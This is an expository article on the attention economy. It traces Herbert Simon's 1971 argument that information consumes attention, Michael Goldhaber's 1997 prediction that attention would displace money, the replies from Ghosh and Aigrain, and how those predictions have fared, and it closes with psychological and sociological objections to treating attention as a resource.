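# Attention as a scarce resource in the digital economy: the argument and its critics

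## Why attention can be scarce when information is plentiful

An attention economy is a system in which people and firms compete for the limited attention of others. The term also refers to the claim that modern economies increasingly work this way, because information has become cheap and plentiful while people can take in little more of it than before. Herbert Simon, an American scholar of how organisations make decisions who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, made the core argument in a 1971 lecture. Michael Goldhaber made the boldest version of it in a 1997 essay, predicting that attention would displace money. Most discussion today concerns search engines, social media and other free online services funded by advertising.

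### Simon's lecture

Simon's "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World" is about firms and government offices, but it begins its explanation with rabbits. In the passages reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist, Simon's neighbours buy their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the neighbourhood becomes rich in rabbits. Whether there are too many depends on how much lettuce there is for them to eat. As the rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce, even if the gardens grow as much as before. Information uses up attention as rabbits use up lettuce, because every message takes some of its recipient's attention. In Simon's much-quoted phrase, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

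In Simon's argument, attention can become scarcer even if its supply stays fixed, because more information competes for it. The argument does not assume that people concentrate less well than they used to.

Simon also argued that in an information-rich world, most of the burden of information falls on the people who receive it rather than those who produce and send it, because recipients have to spend attention to take it in. Suppose a manager sends a memo to 2,000 employees and each needs 3 minutes to read it. Together they spend 100 hours reading, however long the manager spent writing. Because almost none of those hours are the manager's own, the manager has little reason to ask whether the memo is worth them. Spending another hour to cut it to a 2-minute read would save the readers about 33 hours in total.

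Information can be worth having even when its cost is high. Simon used to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions, and Simon allowed that the benefits perhaps still outweighed the cost.

The 100-hour figure also depends on everyone reading the memo. If all 2,000 employees saw that it did not concern them and deleted it after five seconds, the total would drop to under three hours. The harm done by abundant information therefore depends on how well people ignore what does not concern them. Simon thought people were rather bad at this, because their habits came from a time when books were hard to get, and most people still could not bring themselves to throw away a bound volume. But he granted that people had long had rules of thumb for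 coping with more talk than they could process, such as a father's advice never to sign anything in front of a salesman.

Simon proposed a design rule for organisations. A new computer system or department reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information that others used to receive than it sends out. It can do this by storing information that others would otherwise have received, or by condensing it. Simon measured the saving in hours of attention, in a passage that *Information and Attention*, a recent commentary on the lecture, quotes at length. Suppose twelve managers each read ten reports that take half an hour apiece, for a total of 60 hours. An analyst reads all ten (5 hours), writes a summary (2 hours) and sends the managers only the summary, which takes each of them 10 minutes to read. The total falls to 9 hours. If the managers read the summary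 and still read the reports, the total rises to 69 hours.

*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reprints Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever world events were lively. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and the staff could read any faster.

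In the discussion after the lecture, Karl Deutsch identified a weakness in the rule. By Caulfield's account, he argued that organisations need some redundancy, because a single bottleneck can eliminate information that turns out to matter. The twelve managers save 51 hours by trusting one analyst's judgement of what was important in the reports, and they will not easily find out if that judgement was poor.

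### What makes attention a scarce resource

Economists call a resource scarce when it is limited relative to the uses people have for it, so that using it for one purpose means giving up another. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. For an employee who reads the memo, it is whatever else those 3 minutes of concentration would have achieved, which may be a lot on a busy morning and almost nothing on a slow afternoon. A resource is rivalrous when one use of it excludes another. Attention is rivalrous, but information is not, since the 2,000th reader finds the memo as complete as the first did.

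In *The Economics of Attention*, a survey of research in psychology and economics, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2025) define attention as the allocation of a "scarce, rivalrous mental resource" to some of the tasks that involve processing information, which leaves less of it for the rest. They add that most of this allocation happens automatically, but that it counts as attention only if the person could in principle control it. Strictly, this definition makes attention the act of allocating the resource, though they also use the word for the resource itself, as people do in ordinary speech.

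Some of the evidence for rivalry comes from a 1957 experiment, described by Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, in which Fairbanks, Guttman and Miron played listeners two passages of prose at once, one in each ear. The listeners could follow only one, but they had little trouble understanding a single passage played at double speed. So the limit, at least for speech, applies less to the quantity of information than to the number of separate streams, which complicates Simon's picture a little.

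People also cannot store attention, as they can money and most other scarce things. An idle hour on a train does not give a person an extra hour of concentration that evening. People therefore have to decide at every moment where to direct their attention, and deciding uses attention too. Even a disciplined recipient with two hundred unread messages has to use some attention to work out which ones to ignore.

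### Directed and captured attention

People usually don't deliberate about where to look, and they could not get through a day if they did. Psychologists distinguish attention that a person directs ("top-down") from attention that a stimulus captures ("bottom-up"). Directed attention depends on the person's goals, memories and beliefs, as when someone strains to hear one voice in a crowd. Captured attention responds to a feature of the surroundings, such as a sudden noise, a moving image or the sound of one's own name across a room. Capture is faster, by up to ten times according to Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, but directed attention lasts longer.

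Deliberate attention and attention captured by something conspicuous interfere with each other. In a 2013 experiment, Pinto and colleagues asked people to find the letter inside a diamond among other letters inside circles. People took significantly longer when one of the circles was a different colour, although the colour had nothing to do with the task. Advertisers rely on the same effect when they make a banner flash.

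Loewenstein and Wojtowicz propose a third category for feelings such as boredom, curiosity and absorption, which they think the other two leave out. These feelings arise involuntarily but affect attention by making it more or less pleasant to continue with something. Someone who scrolls through social media for an hour longer than intended has not quite chosen to do so, but no loud noise caused it either. Economists usually infer what people value from what they spend their resources on, but an hour on a website is weaker evidence of value than a purchase. A buyer has to hand over money, whereas people can give something their attention before they have decided to.

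### Why time and clicks are not attention

Nobody can measure attention directly, so firms and researchers count things that tend to accompany it, mainly time and clicks. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz observe that economists have often treated time and attention as the same because attention takes time. But time can also pass without attention. Someone making tea can do something else while the kettle boils, as long as they notice when it has finished, and if the kettle whistles, they don't have to keep checking.

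Some of the most familiar statistics in this area measure time rather than attention. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz cite estimates that the average person spends about six and a half hours a day on the internet and that a third of American adults are online "almost constantly". A person who is online almost constantly is also working, cooking and talking to other people, and these figures do not measure how that person divides their attention.

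Clicks are an imperfect measure of attention. A click shows that someone opened a page but not whether they read it, and a reader who learns all they wanted from the headline attends to it without clicking. Online services group clicks, replies, likes and time spent as "engagement" and use the total as a stand-in for attention or interest. Laboratory measures are better but still ambiguous. Eye tracking can show that someone looked at a price for a long time, but the person may have cared about the price or found it hard to understand. A quick glance is just as ambiguous. A firm that tries to raise one of these measures may well do so without getting any more attention.

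### How a free service makes money

Advertisers pay for social media sites that are free to users. *Why Are Some Social Media Sites Free to Use?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2023) likens such a site to a farmers' market. Both are platforms, businesses that bring two groups together to deal with each other, and a platform can charge the two groups different prices. In *The Economics of Attention Markets*, Evans (2017) describes how a platform acquires consumers' time by offering them a bundle of content and advertisements, then sells marketers the chance to deliver messages during that time. Suppose a service has 1,000 users who each see 20 advertisements a day, and advertisers pay one cent for each advertisement shown. It earns $200 a day. If it began to charge users 5 cents a day and a quarter of them left, the remaining 750 would bring in 25 cents each, or $187.50. The service stays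 free because it loses 20 cents a day in advertising revenue for every user who leaves. The risk of losing users also limits the ad load, the share of what users see that is advertising. If the price per advertisement stays the same, doubling the number to 40 raises revenue only if fewer than half the users leave.

Peitz (2024) lists money, exposure to advertising and personal data as things an audience can give in return for a service, and a single service may collect all three.

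Whether users gain from the exchange is disputed. Evans argues that they value the content more than they dislike the advertisements. That is plausible when people can refuse the bundle of content and advertisements, but Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe video screens that play advertisements in lifts, where passengers can't demand compensation and can escape only by taking the stairs. They call such effects attentional externalities, an externality being a harm or benefit that one person's choice brings to someone else. Simon's memo also imposes one. A free website falls somewhere between a bundle people can refuse and the screens in a lift. Its users chose to visit, but a pop-up advertisement for a weight-loss programme, another of Loewenstein and Wojtowicz's examples, can still mislead them, interrupt something they were enjoying and remind them of a worry about their bodies.

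### Three claims under one name

People who speak of an attention economy may mean that attention is limited, that competition for it shapes markets, or that it is replacing money. Each claim needs different evidence. The first is the easiest to support, and the experiments in which listeners heard a voice in each ear provide some of that support. Some researchers, however, doubt that attention is a single resource that can run short.

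Attention can be scarce without competition for it shaping markets. Simon's overloaded organisation has too many memos but no market in attention. To show that such competition shapes markets, one would need evidence that firms set prices, design products, or win and lose business differently because their audiences can attend to only so much. The revenues of search engines and social media make this likely, but they do not show how much of the firms' behaviour it explains, or whether a court or regulator could measure the competition.

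Goldhaber's prediction that attention would displace money requires much more than attention being scarce. People would have to earn attention, keep it and pay with it as they now do with money. Free services are an awkward example for this view because advertisers still pay them in cash, and they pay their engineers and electricity bills in dollars. Attention also can't be stored, so anyone hoping to grow rich in it would need to turn it into something more durable, such as fame.

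## Goldhaber's 1997 essay, Ghosh's reply and the fate of the predictions

Goldhaber, a former theoretical physicist, wrote *The Attention Economy* as a talk for a conference on the "Economics of Digital Information" at Harvard in January 1997, and *First Monday*, an online journal, published it that spring. Simon had asked how people in organisations could make good use of their attention, whereas Goldhaber asked why people try to get attention from others. Everyone already had more information than they could use, and Goldhaber argued that people kept putting out more because they hoped others would notice them.

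### Where the idea came from

Charlie Warzel's 2021 *New York Times* profile of Goldhaber, reprinted by New York Beacon, describes him as taking the term "attention economy" from Simon in the mid-1980s. In EyeQuant's interview *In Conversation with Michael Goldhaber*, Goldhaber instead recalled having the idea in 1983 or 1984, when he knew Simon's work only vaguely, did not find it very interesting and had not seen the line about a poverty of attention. He also thought Simon had missed the main point, which was how much people want to receive attention.

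Several others reached similar ideas. *On paying attention* (Thorngate, 1988) set out six principles of "attentional economics" and argued that as information outgrows attention, people's decisions about what to attend to become harder and more arbitrary. *The Economy of Attention* (Franck, 1993), first published in the German magazine *Merkur*, treats celebrity as a form of capital that earns interest. In 1994, the rhetoric scholar Richard Lanham spoke to American research librarians about the economics of attention.

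Goldhaber knew of Thorngate and Lanham by 1997, and thought his argument was stronger because they had reached similar conclusions independently. Their agreement does support the claim that attention is scarce and important, but it adds little support for the claim about money. In Franck's account, the mass media sell advertisers the attention they collect, so money is still in use. In *The Economics of Attention* (2006), Lanham expected intellectual property to become more central to the economy, whereas Goldhaber expected it to wither.

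### The argument in ten steps

The essay wanders, as talks do, but its argument comes to this:

1. Scarcity governs economies, because people organise their efforts around getting what is in short supply.
2. Information is not scarce. There is too much of it, and anyone who has a piece of it online can share it.
3. Attention travels in the opposite direction to information. When a page reaches a reader, some of the reader's attention goes to its writer.
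4. Attention is scarce, because each person has a limited amount, and people want it, some of them without limit.
5. One performer can hold many people's attention at once by giving each of them illusory attention, the feeling that the performer is attending to them personally.
6. Someone who has an audience's attention can pass it on to another person.
7. Attention lasts in the memories of those who paid it, so whoever received it owns a kind of property.
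8. People divide into stars, who receive far more attention than they pay, and fans, who pay more than they receive.
9. Money flows to people who have attention, but money cannot reliably buy attention.
10. As attention gets people more of what they need, they have less use for money, and money loses its importance.

Goldhaber used the conference as a small model of an attention economy. For a few days, the people there would take food and chairs for granted and spend their time deciding whom to listen to, perhaps hoping for a turn as the star themselves. The chair would pass her audience's attention to him by introducing him, and he could pass it to a friend by pointing them out. As a modest example of the power that comes with attention, he planned to mention panda bears, which would make the listeners think of them, and then ask everyone who had pictured one to raise a hand. He thought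 this power could extend to getting someone to fetch a glass of water or a sandwich.

But someone outside the hall had made the sandwich and presumably charged for it. Goldhaber recognized this gap and suggested that if the whole world became an attention economy, growing food and giving it to someone could itself be a way of paying attention to them, as when a parent feeds a child.

Goldhaber's most original idea is illusory attention, the listener's feeling that a speaker is attending to them personally. He regarded ordinary conversation as mainly an exchange of attention, in which both sides expect a fairly equal share. Talking at a friend for half an hour without a pause would cause offence. An audience of 300 will accept a talk of the same length, although the speaker receives 150 hours of attention and could not recognise most of the listeners afterwards. Goldhaber argued that a good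 speaker creates an expectation and then meets it, for instance by hinting at a conclusion, so that each listener feels the speaker has attended to a need of theirs. They may even feel they owe the speaker something.

Illusory attention would explain how attention can concentrate on a few people without the rest feeling cheated, and it fits some cases well, such as the television presenter who looks into the camera. But Goldhaber stretched the idea to cover nearly anything that holds an audience's interest. Plenty of people enjoy a thriller without feeling that its author is attending to them. If illusory attention means only that a work is interesting, the audience is exchanging its attention for entertainment, which economists could already explain before the internet.

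Goldhaber used memory to answer the problem that nobody can store attention. A reader who comes across an author they read as a child thirty years earlier remembers the name and is more willing to pay attention again, so the author has kept something from those first hours of reading. This is an odd sort of property, because the author cannot sell it, divide it or check how much is left.

In *The Attention Economy and the Net*, published in the German online magazine *Telepolis*, Goldhaber argued that machines would not relieve the shortage of attention either. He thought that only a being that wants attention can give it, and that a computer that could really attend to people would demand as much attention as it gave. His claim that the supply of attention is fixed depends on this guess about minds.

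Goldhaber argued that money cannot reliably buy attention. He asked his listeners to imagine that he had paid them to sit through a reading of the phone book. Their minds would indeed wander, however large the fee, but the example supports only the narrower claim that money is a poor way to make a large audience care about something dull. Therapists, tutors and lawyers sell their attention by the hour, and most of their clients get roughly what they paid for.

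### Dukes in the New World

Goldhaber relied on an analogy for the last step of his argument, from stars who attract money to a world that hardly uses it. When Europeans began to settle the Americas, feudal lords expected to fill the new land with dukes, earls and serfs. But the market economy suited the new land better, grew strong there and then completed its takeover of Europe. Goldhaber thought that the people who ran the money economy were making the same mistake about cyberspace.

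In *The Attention Economy and the Net*, a draft of the same talk, Goldhaber (1997) drew two rules from the history. People keep using the forms of the old economy long after they have started to live by the new one, and the old kind of wealth flows to those who hold the new kind. Rich merchants bought titles and married into noble families, although they did not need titles to be rich. Fans now pay money to film stars in the same way. Goldhaber expected money, like titles, to survive but not be very important.

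Goldhaber also argued that the old economy would lose momentum because material goods had become abundant. He thought the rich countries had come close to one car per driver by about 1965. A second car is worth less than the first, since nobody can drive two at once, and he could not imagine a car ten times better than the ones on sale. People also had more food than they could eat and more clothes than they could wear. With those wants largely satisfied, he expected them to put their energy into getting attention, because nobody ever has too much of it.

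This argument is persuasive for cars and shirts, but less so for housing in a crowded city or nursing care in old age, which factories cannot produce in whatever quantity people want. As long as these stay scarce, people will need some way to decide who gets them.

### Ghosh and Aigrain

Rishab Aiyer Ghosh, the managing editor of *First Monday*, replied in the next issue with *Economics is dead. Long live economics!* (Ghosh, 1997). Goldhaber had thanked him at the end of the essay for comments or encouragement. Ghosh agreed that attention was the scarce resource online and thought "attention economy" a better name than "information economy", but he objected to Goldhaber's claim that the old economic concepts would be useless there.

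Goldhaber had listed money, prices and the laws of supply and demand together as out of date. Ghosh replied that this was like confusing a six-cylinder engine with the law of conservation of mass. Supply and demand work without money, because scarcity also sets the terms of trade in barter. Suppose a kilo of rice trades for one metre of cloth or one fish. If the rice crop fails, a kilo of rice might fetch two metres of cloth or two fish. If the cotton crop then fails as well, the kilo of rice fetches one metre of cloth again, but still two fish.

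Ghosh argued that marginal utility, the value to someone of one more unit of a good, also applies to attention. It tends to fall as a person gets more of the good, and his example was that 365 *Die Hard* films would bore a viewer more than five would. Goldhaber had noticed the effect too, writing that repetition loses attention and that the new economy would therefore run on endless originality. He saw this as a contrast with factory production, while Ghosh saw it as a standard economic law. Ghosh added that one more viewer means something different to Oprah Winfrey, with an audience of 50 million, than to Goldhaber, with 500, and that marginal utility is the tool for comparing the two.

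None of this shows that money will last, because a world of barter would obey supply and demand too. Ghosh argued separately that people accept money as a proxy for other things, and that it is worthless once they stop accepting it, as in Germany between the wars. Attention, like food, is a good that people value for itself. Such a good can become a currency, as gold, cattle and cigarettes have done, but only if people widely trust it as a stable proxy. Ghosh saw little sign that they trusted attention like that. He thought it was one of several valued things that people traded online. The advertising industry was already buying and selling it for money.

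Later research has supported Ghosh on method. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz's survey, whose abstract Conversable Economist quotes, treats attention as a way to explain behaviour that violates classical theory, so economists have had to amend their tools but have not abandoned them. Ghosh conceded that most people who gave things away online were not driven by money. His *Cooking pot markets* (1998) describes free software and other free goods on the internet as an implicit barter economy, in which contributors act rationally and receive intangible rewards.

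Goldhaber continued the exchange in July 1997 with *What's the Right Economics for Cyberspace?*, and Philippe Aigrain, a computer scientist at the European Commission, joined it that September with *Attention, Media, Value and Economics*. Aigrain (1997) thought both men had overlooked that attention has only potential value until some arrangement for exchange makes that value actual, and that the arrangement depends on the medium.

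Aigrain worked out what he paid for music in ECUs, the unit that preceded the euro. Radio cost him about 0.05 ECU an hour, his CDs 1.2 and a concert 20. Goldhaber could explain the price of the concert by saying that live performers give more illusory attention, but that would not explain the gap between the CD and the radio. Aigrain's explanation was that people pay for what they can do with a work as well as for the experience of attending to it. The owner of a CD can choose when to play it, for instance to friends after dinner.

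He also thought an attention economy would grow only if giving attention to others helped people get attention themselves. Someone who reads a book and reviews it on Amazon gets a little attention this way. Video streamers now do the same when they play other people's songs and clips and comment on them.

### Could attention do the work of money?

Goldhaber was inconsistent about what would replace money. In the *Telepolis* version, he wrote that a pure attention economy has no money, nor anything much like a market. But in *Attention Shoppers*, a blunter essay for *Wired* in December 1997 that survives in RealKM's copy, he agreed with two writers who had called attention "the hard currency of cyberspace". In *The Real Nature of the Emerging Attention Economy* (2006), he told a conference of programmers that attention was the currency they should aim for.

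Goldhaber's own essay contains the best objection to treating attention as a currency. He wrote that money works because dollars are interchangeable and so are quarts of non-fat milk. If either were not, milk would have no price. Neither attention nor illusory attention comes in identical units. Goldhaber concluded that the old kind of exchange would break down in the new economy, but it follows just as well that people would keep using dollars for anything they wanted to price.

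Without currency, people must rely on barter and gifts, so a baker who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants bread. Goldhaber tried to show in *Wired* how someone might get a car on these terms. He imagined carmaking as a loose community of designers and workshops gathered around thousands of stars and minor stars. Its members also belonged to other communities, so a woman with enough attention could get a car through people who belonged to both her own circle and the carmaking one. On this account, a popular botanist with no admirers in the car trade could not get a car.

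Heitmayer (2024), in *The Second Wave of Attention Economics*, makes the best case that social media have since removed some of these difficulties. Heitmayer distinguishes flow attention, which people give from moment to moment and cannot save, from "calcified" attention, which platforms record as views, likes and followers. This record can be counted and lasts. It also helps its owner attract more attention, because YouTube considers a video's views when deciding whom to show it to, and it brings in money from sponsors. One company has offered influencers a credit card and judged their creditworthiness partly by how many followers they had.

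Economists usually expect money to serve as a measure of value, a store of value and a means of payment. Follower counts roughly do the first two, but they don't work as a means of payment. A streamer cannot pay a landlord with 500 followers, and the influencers' credit card lends dollars. When a drinks company pays a streamer $1,000 to mention its product, the company has $1,000 less, but the streamer keeps every follower except any who leave because of the advertisement. Heitmayer compares the deal to taking out a loan on an audience.

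In Heitmayer's account, the closest thing to an attention currency is Bits, a token that viewers of the live-streaming site Twitch could either buy or earn by watching advertisements. Heitmayer acknowledges that even with Bits, somebody ultimately pays cash.

Units of attention also differ in kind, even when they can be counted. The Economist's *Economics of Attention* (2025) observes that "pay attention" can mean "look at this" or "stop daydreaming", and compares the difficulty of adding up such different things to the trouble economists have had with "capital", a word that covers everything from lathes to office blocks. Economists can at least add up lathes and office blocks by what they cost, but attention would have no such common measure in a world without money.

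Goldhaber told EyeQuant that money was becoming meaningless because it now consisted of electronic blips. He grouped it with things that people make once and can then copy everywhere, like a photograph. But banks keep records to prevent such copying. When a customer sends someone $50, the bank takes it out of the customer's account, whereas someone who sends a friend a photograph still has it.

### How the predictions have fared

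Goldhaber listed the developments he expected "over the next decade or so", that is, by about 2007. Judging his predictions as of 2026 gives them nearly twenty extra years to come true.

Goldhaber's most accurate prediction was that individuals would reach audiences directly, without what he called corporate packaging. When few people had the bandwidth for it, he foresaw writers adding pictures, voice recordings and video to their text to give readers a fuller sense of who they were. According to Heitmayer, viewers watched 7 to 8 billion hours a quarter on Western live-streaming platforms alone in the early 2020s. But most people who reach audiences this way depend on a platform, usually one owned by a large company. Goldhaber had expected almost everyone to have a personal website, but most people instead have an account on a site that someone else owns.

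Warzel was just leaving the *New York Times* for Substack, a service through which writers sell newsletters to their readers, when Esposito (2021) published an interview with him in *Maybe the kind of reform that we want…*. He now writes his newsletter for *The Atlantic*, according to Penguin Random House's *Charlie Warzel*. A journalist with a following had become able to sell directly to readers, but a magazine evidently still had something to offer such a writer.

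Goldhaber was about half right about copying. He advised publishers not to charge for websites and to let passages from their books circulate freely, because copies are publicity. Much online publishing has worked that way. He also called intellectual property a "foolish and losing proposition" in the long run, and the music industry is a fair test of that claim. Heitmayer notes that streaming has almost entirely replaced the sale of copies, and that services give listeners as much access as possible and pay artists by how much people listen. Paying artists this way fits Goldhaber's ideas. But streaming services depend on licences, which are valuable because of copyright, and this is closer to what Lanham expected.

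Goldhaber himself still asked for payment for some uses of his writing. On *Michael H. Goldhaber's Site*, last revised in 2006, he allowed free quotation of up to 200 words. Small non-profit publications could reprint whole articles if they paid the highest rate that any of their authors received. He regretted that these terms were necessary while the new economy was "not yet fully established".

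Goldhaber's prediction that attention would concentrate on stars is harder to assess than it seems. In a 2006 talk, he pointed out that if everyone produces the equivalent of one book a year and reads 300, the average book has 300 readers, whatever technology people use. In a population of a million, that makes 300 million readings. If the most popular 1% of books took half of them, those books would average 15,000 readers each, and the other 99% would average about 150. The web may give everyone a chance to reach a global audience, but there isn't enough attention for everyone to get one.

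The evidence is limited, but it points in the direction Goldhaber expected. Heitmayer, drawing on research from 2019, reports that most people who stream live video earn nothing from it and do not build much of an audience. In the SICSS interview *Attention, Platforms, and What the AI Era Opens Up for CSS* (2026), the communication researcher Sandra González-Bailón argues that an engaged minority gets far too much attention. However, an engaged minority of users is not quite the same as a class of stars. Neither observation shows how creators' incomes are spread, or whether attention is more concentrated now than when a few television networks had most of the American evening audience. The prediction was not daring in any case, since Goldhaber cited *The Winner-Take-All Society*, in which the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook had already documented the star system spreading from sport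 and entertainment into the professions.

Goldhaber's forecasts about organisations mostly failed. He expected companies to become temporary projects, like film productions, and wrote in *Wired* that corporations would "pretty much disappear". He thought even Harvard would lose its coherence as an institution. Yet the companies that gained most from the competition for attention, such as Google and Facebook, became some of the largest corporations in the world.

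Facebook also poses a problem for Goldhaber's theory. As he pointed out to EyeQuant, people who look at Facebook are attending to their friends and hardly notice the company. He meant this as a reminder that businesses get little attention. But if money flows to those who have attention, it should have gone to those friends, and a large share went to Facebook instead.

Goldhaber thought that Bill Gates's real wealth lay more in attention than in Microsoft shares, and that the shares would fall steeply if Gates announced a move to another company. Gates gave up full-time work at Microsoft in 2008, and the company has since become worth many times as much. This is only a rough test of the claim, because he left gradually and for a charity, so investors had years to adjust and no rival firm to move their money to. Still, Microsoft evidently kept most of its value without him.

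Publishing has not gone as Goldhaber predicted either. He thought publishing companies would hardly be necessary, editors and designers would eventually work unpaid, and nobody would profit from books or almost any other attention-getting object. Publishers still sell printed books, and Warzel, who has his own newsletter and following, has a page on the website of one of the largest publishers. People do a lot of unpaid work online, as Ghosh's cooking-pot economy would suggest, but others are still paid for theirs.

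Goldhaber has so far been wrong about money. He expected people with plenty of it to find it less and less worth the trouble of using, and the desire for it to fade. In 2026 successful streamers collect money from subscriptions, donations and sponsors, and viewers pay extra to have their names appear on the screen. Even Heitmayer, who thinks attention could eventually take over money's role, concedes that a full attention economy is still far from reality.

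Attention may well affect where money goes. *How the Attention Economy Is Devouring Gen Z*, a July 2025 podcast with the economics commentator Kyla Scanlon, credits it with reshaping the cryptocurrency market and venture capital for AI. But an investor who backs a company because everyone is talking about it still hopes to make money. Nehrlich (1997), who heard Goldhaber speak at Stanford in January 1997, came away with a milder version of the prediction. In *Ramblings and thoughts from Jan. 14, 1997*, the prediction is that money would matter less, except perhaps as a counter for where attention lies. That version has held up better, and it leaves money with a lasting role.

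Goldhaber's main numerical argument was that attention transactions already outnumbered monetary ones. In 2006 he multiplied the number of transactions in a lifetime by the number of people one might deal with and by the intensity of each encounter. The result was 1 for feudalism, 20,000 for the market economy and 30 billion for the attention economy, though he expected the measure to hold only very roughly. Attention transactions surely do outnumber monetary ones, but that proves little, because more frequent transactions aren't necessarily more important. A tenant may look at 300 posts in a day and pay rent only once a month, but still needs money for the rent.

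It is also hard to say what Goldhaber would have accepted as evidence against him. He observed that armour and tournaments were at their most gorgeous when feudalism was nearly over, and he saw the stock-market boom and basketball players' record contracts of the 1990s as the same kind of decadence. On that view, a growing obsession with money is a sign that money is nearing its end, but a shrinking obsession would presumably be a sign of that too.

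### What Goldhaber said later

In *The value of openness in an attention economy*, Goldhaber (2006) complained that people misunderstood the term "attention economy" as a variant of the money economy, and insisted that it meant an entirely new system. He still thought that groups built on openness might replace firms and universities and make the pursuit of money largely irrelevant.

When Warzel tracked him down on a landline in 2021, Goldhaber was 78, mostly retired and almost absent from the internet apart from a Twitter account. Warzel called him a prophet and credited him with foreseeing online influencers, oversharing, reality television and increased shamelessness in politics. The list omits Goldhaber's predictions that money would end and corporations would disappear. The successful predictions on it concern what people will do to get attention, which Goldhaber thought Simon had neglected.

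Goldhaber warned readers on his website that the new economy was no utopia. In *Wired* he named three dangers: huge inequality between stars and fans, too little time to think, and people so absorbed by competing demands on their attention that they neglect those around them, especially children. In 2021 he told Warzel that having attention means having power, and that some people would get huge amounts of it and use it badly. He regarded Donald Trump as a near-perfect product of the attention economy, and found it "amazing and disturbing" to see how far things had gone.

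## The objection that attention is not a resource

Simon compared attention to lettuce, and Goldhaber wrote of people having a stock of it. Both treated it as a resource. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have objected to this for different reasons, and their objections don't all apply to the same claims. An argument that refutes Goldhaber's prediction about money may not affect Simon's point about memos.

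### Several limits instead of one

Fairbanks, Guttman and Miron's listeners could follow one passage at double speed but not two at once, although both tasks delivered about the same number of words per minute. If words used up a single stock of attention, the two tasks should have been about equally hard. Speech does become difficult to follow at much more than double speed, but that limit does not explain why listeners could not follow two voices.

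People can combine some other tasks more easily. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz cite a 1972 experiment by Allport, Antonis and Reynolds, who found that people could attend to one spoken message, but not two, while taking in visual scenes or sight-reading music.

The usual explanation is that the brain has many capacities, and one can run short while others do not. The eye sees sharply only near the centre of its field of view, so people have to choose where to point it. Working memory, which holds whatever someone is thinking about, has room for about seven items, with separate stores for sounds and images. People need cognitive control, the ability to override a habit, to name the colour of the ink when the word "green" appears in red. In 2011 Chun and colleagues concluded that researchers should "abandon the view of attention as a unitary construct or mechanism".

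Some critics also reject the idea that attention drains with use. The theory of ego depletion, which Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998, holds that exerting self-control leaves a person with less of it until the supply refills. Psychologists have disputed the theory, and some evidence about attention fits it badly. People get worse at dull laboratory tasks within about ten minutes, but according to Scientific American's *How to recover your shrinking attention span*, a feature that *Nature* first ran in May 2026, paying them for accuracy can slow the decline. Payment would not have this effect if the decline came from a supply running out.

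Attention can be limited at any given moment without being a supply that gets used up. A road, similarly, can carry only so many cars an hour, although traffic does not use up the road. Simon's memo example depends only on this kind of limit, because someone reading the memo cannot read something else at the same time.

Loewenstein and Wojtowicz accept that attention is several things but think economists can often treat it as one. This works when only one limit matters, as when whether shoppers notice a product on a low shelf depends on where they look. It also works when several capacities are used so closely together that they run short at the same time. Working memory and cognitive control are used this way when someone makes a plan or thinks through the risks of a decision, the kind of thinking economists most want to explain.

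Daniel Kahneman, who studied attention before he turned to behavioural economics, supplied some of the evidence. In research published in 1970, he gave people two tasks at once and paid them for either task only if they did the main one perfectly. They protected the main task completely and used whatever capacity was left from moment to moment on the other. He also found that people divided their attention differently when the rewards changed, as a household buys different things when prices change.

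These results are good evidence that people can budget attention between two tasks, but it is less clear what they are budgeting. Kahneman identified attention with mental effort, but Bruya and Tang object in *Is attention really effort?* (2018) that he never clearly defined effort. Kahneman also thought the supply of attention could expand somewhat when a task demanded it, which fits poorly with Goldhaber's assumption that it is fixed.

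Having several limits does not rule out an economic treatment either. A farmer can be short of water and have plenty of land, and both are still resources. Navon and Gopher's *On the economy of the human-processing system* (1979) offers such a treatment, in which the mind has several mechanisms, each with its own capacity to divide among tasks. Navon later had doubts, and in the title of a 1984 paper he asked whether resources were a "theoretical soup stone", after the folk tale in which a stone gets the credit for a soup made from other ingredients. Two tasks may interfere with each other, like two conversations in a small room, without drawing on a common supply. That is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but it matters less to an economist, because if doing one task spoils the other, the person still has to give one of them up.

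The psychological evidence is therefore compatible with the claim that attention is limited, as long as attention isn't treated as a single stock. It complicates the claim that competition for attention shapes markets, because separate limits affect which activities compete with each other. A podcast competes with other podcasts and with conversation, but hardly at all with washing up, whereas a subtitled film competes with all three. The evidence does most damage to the claim that attention is replacing money, because a currency needs a common unit and separate limits make one even harder to find.

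### Paying attention without handing it over

"Paying" attention may be only a figure of speech, because attention is not transferred the way money is. A shop can spend the $5 it receives from a customer. A reader who gives an author five minutes of attention has five minutes fewer for other things, but the author does not gain five extra minutes of concentration.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan makes an objection of this kind to Goldhaber in *The economics of attention vs the sociology of attention*. Attention may well be scarce, he argues, but that does not mean people have a stock of it to allocate. When a fire alarm goes off, an office worker's attention moves from a spreadsheet to the alarm. An economist can call this a reallocation, but the worker did not decide on it, and the term does not explain why the alarm drew the worker's attention when a colleague's cough would not have. Carrigan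 thinks memory raises the same difficulty. People accumulate traces of what they have attended to, and something can revive those traces years later without anyone choosing to allocate attention to them.

Attention also varies in quality, though economic language suggests that one unit is as good as another. Carrigan (2020), in *The quality of attention*, quotes the legal scholar Tim Wu, who contrasts watching an aeroplane pass overhead with being engrossed in a film, and half listening to a professor with listening closely to a marriage proposal.

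The best reply is that labour has most of these properties too, yet it is scarce, and people buy and sell it. A plumber cannot save Tuesday's idle hours for a busy Wednesday, the customer does not acquire the plumber's skill, and an hour from a good plumber is worth more than an hour from a bad one. Nor does a resource have to be under its owner's control. A tenant whose kitchen floods may have to spend Saturday mopping, but the tenant's time is still scarce. If anything, attention needs better protection because others can seize it without asking.

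Matthew Crawford, quoted in The New York Review of Books, complains that when some people treat other people's minds as a resource, they transfer wealth rather than create it. He is objecting to who gains, which makes sense only if people lose something when others capture their attention. Crawford therefore seems to rely on the resource view as much as the advertisers do.

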